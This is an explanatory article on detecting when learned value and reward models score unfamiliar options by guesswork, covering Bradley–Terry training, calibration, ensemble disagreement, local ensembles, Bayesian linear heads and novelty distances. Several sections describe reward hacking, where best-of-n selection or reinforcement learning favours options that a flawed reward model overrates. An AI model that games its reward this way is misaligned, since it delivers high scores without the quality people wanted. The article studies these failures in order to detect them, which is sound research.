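# Detecting when a learned value model is guessing: uncertainty estimates, ensemble disagreement and novelty detection

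## What does it mean for a value model to be guessing?

A value model is a learned function that scores options by how good people would judge them to be. The options might be answers to a question, plans, or movements of a robot arm. People can judge only a tiny share of the options that a computer can generate, so the model scores the rest. It returns a number for any option, including options unlike anything people have judged, and those numbers look no different from the well-founded ones. Scoring such an option is extrapolation, which often works. It becomes guessing when the judgments that people gave would have supported a very different score just as well.

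Much of the evidence on guessing comes from reward models, the value models that developers use to train and steer language models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It learns from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for using comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign consistent scores.

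### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y$ to another response $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

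The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

Fitting the model means adjusting the weights of a neural network until its scores agree with the comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard loss as the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response that the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other. The loss for a comparison is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

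The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A raw score of 7 is therefore neither high nor low, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading it as an absolute utility. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between the model's preference probabilities and people's, taken over the pairs compared in the data. A pair that nobody compares therefore adds nothing to the loss. Comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the gap between A and C, but if an option appears in no comparison, its score depends entirely on how the network generalises.

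### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that judges have compared many descriptions of how a town might turn out. In every description, people either report satisfaction and live well, or do neither. The judges prefer a town with both features to one with neither 88% of the time. One value function gives 2 points for reported satisfaction and ignores everything else. Another gives 2 points only for living well. Both score the good towns 2 points above the bad ones, which yields the observed 88%.

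| Town | Report satisfaction | Live well | Score from satisfaction | Score from living well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, good | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Judged, bad | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| New | yes | no | 2 | 0 |

Now someone proposes a town where people report satisfaction but live badly, perhaps because officials rig the surveys. One function ranks it as high as the best towns anyone has judged, and the other ranks it as low as the worst.

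Many other candidates fit the judgments equally well. If reported satisfaction is worth $u$ points and living well is worth $v$ points, any values with $u + v = 2$ will fit, and the new town scores $u$. That score could be 2, 0 or, with $v = -48$, 50. The comparisons put no bound on $u$, so something else must determine it, such as the network's starting weights or the training method's bias towards simple solutions. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not narrow the range of $u$, but a few dozen involving the new town would narrow it quickly.

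*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a training set that labels real cases of happy people as good and cases of pointless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system following that rule might build animatronic figures. Soares thought it entirely plausible that nobody would remember to include such figures in the data and label them worthless.

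Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, created this situation in small grid worlds. In some of their tasks, an agent had to reach a goal cell while holding a glass of water, which rippled as the agent moved and settled when it stopped. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign of arrival, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. Most of the methods they tried had a fairly high chance of rewarding the wrong feature. On a task with lava to cross, the standard method earned an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread is that large because the return depended on how often a run learned to reward still water.

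High accuracy on comparisons held out for testing does little to ensure that a reward model will produce good behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models did well on such comparisons but produced poor behaviour once an agent optimised them. The learned reward was even higher for that behaviour than for the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward.

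### Missing data and real disagreement

A value model's uncertainty has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more judgments could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the judgments, and it remains however many judgments people add. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

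A preference probability of 0.5 may mean that a thousand judges split evenly or that no judge has ever seen similar responses. If a reward model returns only one score per response, we can't distinguish these cases from its output.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on which features the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that classes which overlap under one description may separate cleanly once another feature is added. If older and younger judges want different things, a model that never receives the judge's age cannot distinguish their disagreement from noise. Such disagreement also affects what the score means. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on context the learner does not observe, Bradley–Terry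 scores rank options by their average chance of winning a comparison, not by expected utility. An option that 60 percent of people slightly prefer can then outrank one that the other 40 percent badly need. More data of the same kind does not fix this problem, which measures of epistemic uncertainty also fail to detect.

An option is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. The judged towns have a support of two combinations, both features or neither, and the new town lies outside it. A batch of almost all good towns would also be out-of-distribution, but its towns would be inside the support, and the value model would still score them accurately. The boundary of the support is harder to draw for text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points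 out that a language model normally gives every allowed finite string some positive probability, so nearly every string is technically inside the support, including strings too improbable to appear in any practical amount of sampling.

### Calibration

An obvious way to check a model's probabilities is to compare them with what people actually choose. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions at that level is correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the size of the bins:

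$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a reward model predicts the winner in ten comparisons, five with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.6. People's choices match three predictions in each group, so accuracy is 0.6 in both. That is 0.3 below the predicted probability in the first group and equal to it in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the comparisons gives a calibration error of $\tfrac{5}{10} \times 0.3 + \tfrac{5}{10} \times 0 = 0.15$.

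A model can have zero calibration error without being able to tell cases apart. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A classifier that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an error of zero. A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 also has zero error if the test counts each pair in both orders, as the test in *RewardUQ* does.

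Expected calibration error cannot detect guessing about options that people have not judged, because it compares a model's probabilities with people's judgments. On the judged towns, both value functions give 0.88 to a choice that people make 88 times in 100, so both have an expected calibration error of zero. Yet at least one of them is badly wrong about the new town. Whether anything can replace judgments on unjudged options is a separate problem.

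### Selection for high scores

Developers use value models' scores to choose between options, which makes guesses more damaging than they would be if the models only scored options that turned up at random. In best-of-n, a system generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Every candidate comes from the same generator, so the method never leaves the generator's support, but Wahi notes that more samples can expose rarer errors in the scorer. If one candidate in a thousand gets an undeserved top score, the system will select such a candidate about 1 percent of the time with ten draws and about 63 percent of the time with a thousand.

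The result is reward hacking, where an option gets a high learned score without the quality that the score was supposed to measure. If a score is too high by the same constant everywhere, as in an example of Wahi's, selecting by it gives the same options as selecting by the true value. The harmful errors are those that vary from option to option, because selection favours the overestimates. If training had settled on $u = 3$ and $v = -1$ in the town example, the town with rigged surveys would score 3, above every town that anyone has judged, and best-of-n would choose it over any of them.

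*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated robot. At each decision, a trained model proposed up to 75 short movements, a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers put errors into the scoring simulator alone, for example by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to its predicted object positions, and rescored the chosen movements accurately. On a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the average noisy score of the chosen movement from 0.119 to 0.196, while its accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed that task with noisy scoring, but reached a 100 percent success rate with accurate scoring.

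The effect was milder across all 60 tasks. Safe completion rose from 43.8 percent with one candidate to 47.0 percent with 75, compared with 49.8 percent with accurate scoring. Selecting on a flawed score gave about half the possible improvement on average, but hurt on some tasks. These errors were artificial rather than the result of gaps in a learned model's data, but selection would favour overestimates from either source.

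### Inductive ambiguity

Some years before reward models became a standard tool for training chatbots, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, described the problem of guessing. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* framed it as the technical question of how to identify the dimensions that a training set neglects, given a model of the world. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treated it more fully in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, under the name "inductive ambiguity identification".

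Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable in which an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to detect brightness, because every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. The story may not be true (Soares tells it with empty woods in place of one set of tanks), but Taylor and colleagues add a case from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, where a classifier told types of bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides. They wanted a classifier that would detect that its training pictures showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and "ask the user for clarification".

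This resembles active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label so that it can reach an accurate model with few labels. It often asks about cases near the boundary of a concept. A program that had settled on brightness could ask about pictures of middling brightness, learn precisely how bright a picture must be, and never check whether the user meant something else. To identify the ambiguity, it would have to ask about a Soviet tank under cloud. An active learner can do that too, provided its set of hypotheses includes both tank type and brightness. Taylor and colleagues also objected that the guarantees of active learning usually require either very simple hypotheses or future cases from a distribution that the learner can already sample, and that a low average error is not enough where a single mistake could be disastrous.

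The closest existing method was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, from 2008. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) explains that a KWIK learner keeps the hypotheses that have done well so far and compares their predictions for each new case. If the predictions lie within a set tolerance of each other, the learner outputs a prediction. Otherwise it outputs a symbol for "ambiguous" and receives a human label. This would work in the towns example, where the remaining hypotheses are all the pairs with $u + v = 2$. Their scores for the new town differ widely, so the learner would output "ambiguous". But efficient KWIK methods exist only for small or simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be in the set. Neural networks are not a simple set, and nobody can guarantee that one of them correctly represents what people value. Ensembles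 apply the same basic idea without the guarantee, by comparing the scores of several separately trained value models.

Asking questions also takes up the programmers' time. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest. Any data set leaves countless features untested, and most of them are irrelevant.

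### What a useful flag must do

A flag for guesses therefore has to stay low on options that the value model scores correctly, or people will start ignoring it. It also has to rise on options that the model scores wrongly. *RewardUQ* measures both. It puts an interval around each score, counts a prediction as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and reports how often predictions are confident and right and how often they are confident and wrong. Extremely wide intervals would eliminate confident mistakes, but they would also eliminate confident correct predictions.

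Rates like these describe an ordinary test set, but a flag also has to work on the options that get selected. Khattar and colleagues tried a filter that discards every movement the flawed simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the best of the rest. With noisy object positions, the number of decisions in which the filter missed an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more movements that looked safe and scored well but broke a constraint. A flag that catches nine errors in ten among random options may catch far fewer among the selected ones, because only the errors it misses are left to be selected.

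## How does disagreement among several value models measure uncertainty?

When many scoring functions fit the same judgments, training a group of value models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores can show where the functions differ. The members learn the same task from different random choices, data samples or starting points, and their disagreement on an option is the spread of their scores for it. In the towns example, one member might learn $u = 1.7$ and another $u = 0.4$. With $u + v = 2$ in both, they agree on every town people have judged but differ by 1.3 points on the town with rigged surveys.

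The standard recipe is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wrote about classification and numerical prediction, but the steps carry over to value models:

1. Choose a number of members $K$. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights and train it on the full data set, shuffled differently for each member.
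3. Score the option with every member.
4. Report the mean of the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ as the value and their spread as the uncertainty.

For reward models, the usual measure of spread is the sample standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

Suppose that five members score a familiar option F and two novel options, A and C.

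| Option | Scores of the five members | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (familiar) | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| A (novel) | 5.0, 1.0, 4.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.09 |
| C (novel) | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

A rule that flags any standard deviation above 0.5 flags A but not F. It misses C, whose true value is 1. All five members overrate C by about 3 points, perhaps because they learned the same wrong rule from the same data. C has the highest mean of the three, so best-of-n would choose it.

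Some algebra shows what the spread can and cannot measure. If the true value of an option is $r^*$, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - r^*)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2 + (\bar r - r^*)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the members. On the right, the first term is their disagreement and the second is the squared error of their mean. For A the disagreement term is 3.5, so the average squared error is at least 3.5 whatever A's true value is, because five different estimates can't all be right. For C the two terms are 0.02 and 9, so almost all of the error is in the second term, which nobody can compute without knowing the true value.

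In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) derive a similar split for the loss of models that predict text, and call the two parts visible and invisible. The invisible part includes errors that every network of a given size makes because none of them can represent the right answer. They found that both parts shrink as language models grow, and that the invisible part shrinks faster. Disagreement among larger models should therefore reveal a larger share of their uncertainty, though how much larger depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself.

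### Disagreement about probabilities

If the members output probabilities, a common measure of disagreement is mutual information. For a comparison of two responses, let $p_k$ be member $k$'s probability that people prefer the first, and $\bar p$ the average over members. The entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the ensemble formula, which also works for more than two classes:

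$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual members, which counts as aleatoric in this formula. The difference between them measures how much we would expect to learn about the outcome if we found out which member is right.

In a comparison of A with F, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the five members' scores into probabilities of 0.96, 0.25, 0.92, 0.15 and 0.90 that people prefer A. The average probability is 0.64, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The entropies of the individual probabilities average 0.51 bits, and the difference, 0.44 bits, is the mutual information. If all five probabilities were 0.64, the entropy of the average would still be 0.95 bits but the mutual information would be zero, suggesting that people would be split between A and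 F.

Mutual information does not distinguish missing data from real disagreement among people when all the members lack the same information. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, the average member entropy includes any uncertainty that all members have in common. If five members all answer 0.5, the mutual information is zero, whether they have learned nothing relevant or have correctly learned that people are evenly divided. For C against F, the members' probabilities that people prefer C lie between 0.87 and 0.89, and the mutual information is below 0.001 bits. But if F is really worth 2, people would prefer C only 27 percent of the time.

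Probabilities also hide differences between extreme scores. A member that puts one response 6 points ahead gives a probability of 0.998, and a member that puts it 12 points ahead gives 0.999994. This difference barely affects mutual information, but it does show in the standard deviation of the scores. Systems that search for the highest score tend to produce such extreme cases.

### What can differ between members

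An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only about things its members learn differently. Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict the text in a large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on human comparisons. Members can diverge at any stage of this process, and the earlier they diverge, the more computation the ensemble requires.

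| What varies | Training cost for $K$ members | Cost of scoring an option | What all members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | $K$ pretraining runs and $K$ fine-tunings | $K$ full passes | Design, source of text, comparisons |
| Fine-tuning seed | One pretraining run, $K$ fine-tunings | $K$ full passes | Also the pretrained starting weights |
| Bootstrapped comparisons | As for the method it accompanies | As for the method it accompanies | Gaps in the full set of comparisons |
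| Low-rank adapters | $K$ cheaper fine-tunings | $K$ passes through one stored network | The frozen pretrained weights |
| Small heads on one frozen network | $K$ very small networks | One pass, plus the heads | Everything the frozen network extracts from the text |
| Dropout masks | One model | Up to $K$ passes | One trained set of weights |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the effects of changing the random seed in pretraining and in fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries and of dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy within each group of 25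 was less than one percentage point. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same run gave one another's top choices higher scores than models from other runs did, so some errors evidently came from pretraining.

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) instead copied one pretrained network for each ensemble member, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised layer that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole network. They suspected that the members were too similar, and conjectured that this is hard to avoid. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because the network stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members alike.

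Gleave and Irving also bootstrapped the data, giving each comparison a random weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. The classical bootstrap instead draws with replacement as many items as the data set holds, which includes about 63 percent of the distinct items. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling gave enough variety. Resampling also cannot supply a missing kind of comparison. The judged towns all have both features or neither, so the towns in every resample do too.

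Models that share part of their training disagree less than models trained independently. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this effect in small character-level language models that branched off from one run at different points. Relative to fully independent runs, the models lost a fraction of the spread equal to roughly $0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$, where $b/T$ is the fraction of training they share. Models that share half of their training lose about 63 percent of the spread, and the formula implies a loss of about 82 percent for those that share nine tenths. Fine-tuned reward models branch even later, but onto a new task with new data, so these numbers may not apply to them.

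Methods that take less compute leave even less room for members to differ. A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the same experiments, ensembles of adapters had two to four times less spread than ensembles whose members branched at the same point and trained all their weights. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of text generators from adapters on a shared network, warns that sharing weights can make the members nearly identical. To counter this, it trains the adapters and the shared network at different learning rates.

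Small heads on a frozen network take the least storage. A model with 2 billion weights takes 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten full copies take 40 gigabytes, while ten simple heads of a few thousand weights each add less than a megabyte. But every head receives the same list of numbers from the frozen network. If that network produces the same numbers for a town with honest surveys and a town with rigged ones, each head will give both towns the same score, however many heads there are. *RewardUQ* tries to preserve the limited variety among heads by penalising each one for moving far from its random starting weights.

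Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, scores the option, and repeats this with other selections. The reduced networks are highly correlated, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

### A separate constant for each prompt

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues write the equivalent models as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt $x$. With a single model, the constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. But each member of an ensemble can learn different constants, so the raw spread of their scores mixes differences in these constants with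 real disagreement.

Suppose F answers some prompt, and the five members happen to add the constants 3, −2, 0, 5 and −6 to all their scores for that prompt. F's scores become 4.9, 0.1, 2.0, 7.2 and −4.2. The mean is still 2.0, but the standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 4.40, more than twice that of A, although each member still compares answers to the prompt in the same way. Taking the lowest score as a cautious estimate would mostly pick out the member with the lowest constant.

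Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to one plain answer about who created Superman. They attribute such variation to limited data and randomness in training, but differences in the arbitrary constants in the models' scores could also produce it.

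The usual fix is to centre the scores during training. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ to the loss for each comparison. Scores of 7 and 5 give a squared sum of 144, while scores of 1 and −1 give zero. Both pairs differ by 2, so the penalty shifts the scores towards 1 and −1 without changing the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Centring matters less for a model used on its own. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of how to train a single reward model, treats the penalty as a common option but leaves it off by default.

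The penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, so the members' constants may differ again on an unusual prompt. A developer can cancel the constants exactly by subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt from its score for the option, then measuring the spread of these differences across members. The variance of preference probabilities, which Gleave and Irving used, is also unaffected by the constants. The reference response should be familiar, or the members' disagreement about it will inflate the spread.

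Centring can worsen selection when developers compare responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to select the best 30 percent of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each response's score the prompt's average score on separately generated reference responses, and selected again. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the subtraction had removed real information about which prompts had better responses. Developers can avoid this by computing the spread from centred scores and using the uncentred mean to select across prompts.

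### The precision of a five-member estimate

An ensemble of five models gives only a rough estimate of the spread in scores. If the scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the relative error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The error is 71 percent for five members and 47 percent for ten. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 members.

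Under the same assumption, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.09 to 0.45 for F and 1.25 to 6.0 for A. So five members are enough to tell A from F, but they could not reliably rank two options with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5.

Selection makes the imprecision worse. By chance, about 7 options in 1,000 will have a measured standard deviation less than a quarter of the true one. A system that searches a large pool for options with high scores and low disagreement will tend to find them.

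The Gaussian assumption is doubtful because A's scores form two clumps, one at 4 to 5 and the other at 0.5 to 1, as if the members had learned two different rules. Members that share a pretrained network also aren't independent draws from all the models that would fit the comparisons, so the spread of their scores is too small. Adding more of these members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't correct this.

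### Local ensembles

Another approach starts from one trained model and estimates how far its weights could move without making the fit much worse. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) does this using the curvature of the training loss. A small change to the weights raises the loss sharply in some directions but barely changes it in others, so models that differ only along these flat directions fit the data about equally well. If moving the weights in a flat direction changes an option's score, the data do not determine that score.

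The curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss curves along them. The method finds the $m$ directions with the largest eigenvalues and treats everything perpendicular to them as flat. If the columns of $U_m$ are the flat directions and $g(x')$ is the gradient of the model's output for the option $x'$ with respect to the weights, the extrapolation score is

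$$\mathcal{E}_m(x') = \lVert U_m^\top g(x') \rVert_2$$

Madras and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, this quantity is proportional to the standard deviation of the outputs of models randomly perturbed within the flat directions, so we can estimate how much those models would disagree without building them.

In the towns example, the loss depends only on $u + v$, so it changes steeply when both weights rise together and stays flat when $u$ rises and $v$ falls by the same amount. Moving in this flat direction doesn't change the predictions for towns with both features or neither, so their extrapolation score is zero. The town with rigged surveys scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. If training always led to $u = 2$, the members of an ordinary ensemble would agree about this town and fail to flag it, but the local method flags it even from that single solution.

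In one test, the training data followed a noisy wave over two separate intervals. Twenty trained networks disagreed most beyond the outer ends of the intervals and much less in the gap between them, though the gap also contained no data. When random points outside the intervals were paired with random points inside them, one network's local score was higher for the outside point in more than 90 percent of pairs, even with only two steep directions removed. On four small data sets, the local score averaged over 20 networks had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.87 with the networks' actual disagreement.

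For a reward model, shifting all the scores for a prompt by a constant is a flat direction. The method should therefore use the gradient of a difference between two scores, or its uncertainty estimate will include uncertainty about the constant. The method also explores only the neighbourhood of one solution. If $m$ is too small, it counts well-determined directions as flat, and if $m$ is too large, it leaves out directions that are flat. The main practical limit is memory, because each steep direction contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Storing ten of them takes about as much space as ten more ensemble members.

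## Can one model tell that an option is unfamiliar?

Local ensembles avoid training several value models but need a lot of memory. Methods that need less memory use only a model's features, the numbers that the network computes from an option just before producing a score. Some estimate how well the data determine how the features affect the score, and others measure how unusual the features are.

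### The Bayesian linear head

The last layer of a reward model usually multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is $r = \theta^\top z$ for features $z$ and weights $\theta$. A Bayesian linear head leaves the rest of the network fixed and treats these weights as uncertain. Before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Each comparison narrows the distribution, but only along the direction in which the features of the two responses differ. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a matrix $H$ adds up these differences, and the uncertainty of an option follows from its inverse:

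$$H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Suppose there are two features and $\lambda = 1$. In 99 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature alone, and in 3 comparisons they differ by 1 in the second alone. $H$ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An option with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. Without data, both would have an uncertainty of 1. Uncertainty also grows with distance, so an option at (5, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.5 even though it lies along the well-studied axis.

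The towns example is the same situation rotated by 45 degrees. If the features are reported satisfaction and living well, every comparison of a good town with a bad one has a difference of (1, 1). After 100 comparisons, the uncertainty is 0.10 for a good town and 0.71 for the town with rigged surveys. After a million, the good town's uncertainty is 0.001 and the other town's is still 0.71, because none of the comparisons separates the two features.

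The full Bayesian calculation also weights each comparison by how uncertain its predicted outcome was. The weight is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and 0.105 when they are 2 points apart. *RewardUQ* omits these weights so that new comparisons can be added to $H$ without recomputing the whole sum. This makes $u$ a relative measure, not an exact standard deviation.

The formula also measures uncertainty from the origin of the feature space, where $u$ is always zero. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out of every difference, so $H$ contains no data about them, but they remain in $z$. Subtracting the features of a reference response from $z$ removes the prompt-only part, as it does for ensembles.

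Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used the same square root in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, but built the matrix from the features of individual responses. If every response in the data is polite, politeness counts as well covered in their matrix, even though no comparison shows what politeness is worth. Their version therefore measures how familiar the features are, while the version built from differences measures how well people's choices determine the features' value. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error of the score is at most a multiple of the square root plus a constant, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

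The researchers also tested the estimate on real networks. They used a reward model with 13 billion weights, in place of people, to label the comparisons for a smaller one with 7 billion. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts it towards responses that the smaller model scores highly. The uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the two reward models' scores widened. It followed the gap more closely than an ensemble of three models with 3 billion weights each, especially on summaries of online posts, and enlarging the ensemble to five did not help. But the gap and the uncertainty both grew during training, so some of the association may reflect general drift. This makes the result weaker evidence that the estimate can pick out the overrated responses among those available at one time.

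*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian head, small heads, low-rank adapters and dropout on three training sets. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but small heads beat it on one training set. Both kinds of head depend heavily on the fixed features. They did well when the network producing those features had already been tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, but did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general-purpose language model.

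### Distances and densities

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an option is, without comparing several value models. The most common kind computes the distance from an option's features to their average over familiar examples. Since some features vary much more than others, researchers usually take the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its normal variation:

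$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the familiar features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has one of 1, an option 5 units from the average along the first feature has a distance of 0.5, and an option 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. If the familiar features followed a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, only 1 percent of familiar examples would have a distance above 3.03, so a threshold there would flag only the second option. Density methods instead flag options whose features have a low probability density. For a single Gaussian, the two methods rank options identically.

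Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied the distance to reward models. They trained a reward model to compress its features, keeping only what helps predict preferences. They then measured how far responses written after reinforcement learning lay from typical responses written before it. In experiments with four language models, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as showing common patterns of reward hacking lay much further from the typical ones than the other responses did. These labels cannot show whether the distance also detects patterns that GPT-4 was not checking for.

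Subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward during training improved the results, though unevenly. For one of the four language models, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the version trained with the penalty on 39.2 percent of harmlessness prompts, and those of the version trained without it on 16.3 percent. On a set of general instructions, the figures were 28.6 and 27.6 percent. Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern of outliers in the features of a standard reward model, so the method appears to depend on the special training.

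### When different options have the same features

A network can discard any information that doesn't help with its training task. One feature for "good town" is enough to fit every comparison in the towns example, so the town with rigged surveys might have the same features as a good one. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and concludes that it makes detecting unfamiliar options from high-level features impossible. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that an option with the same features as a familiar one must also have the same distance and density.

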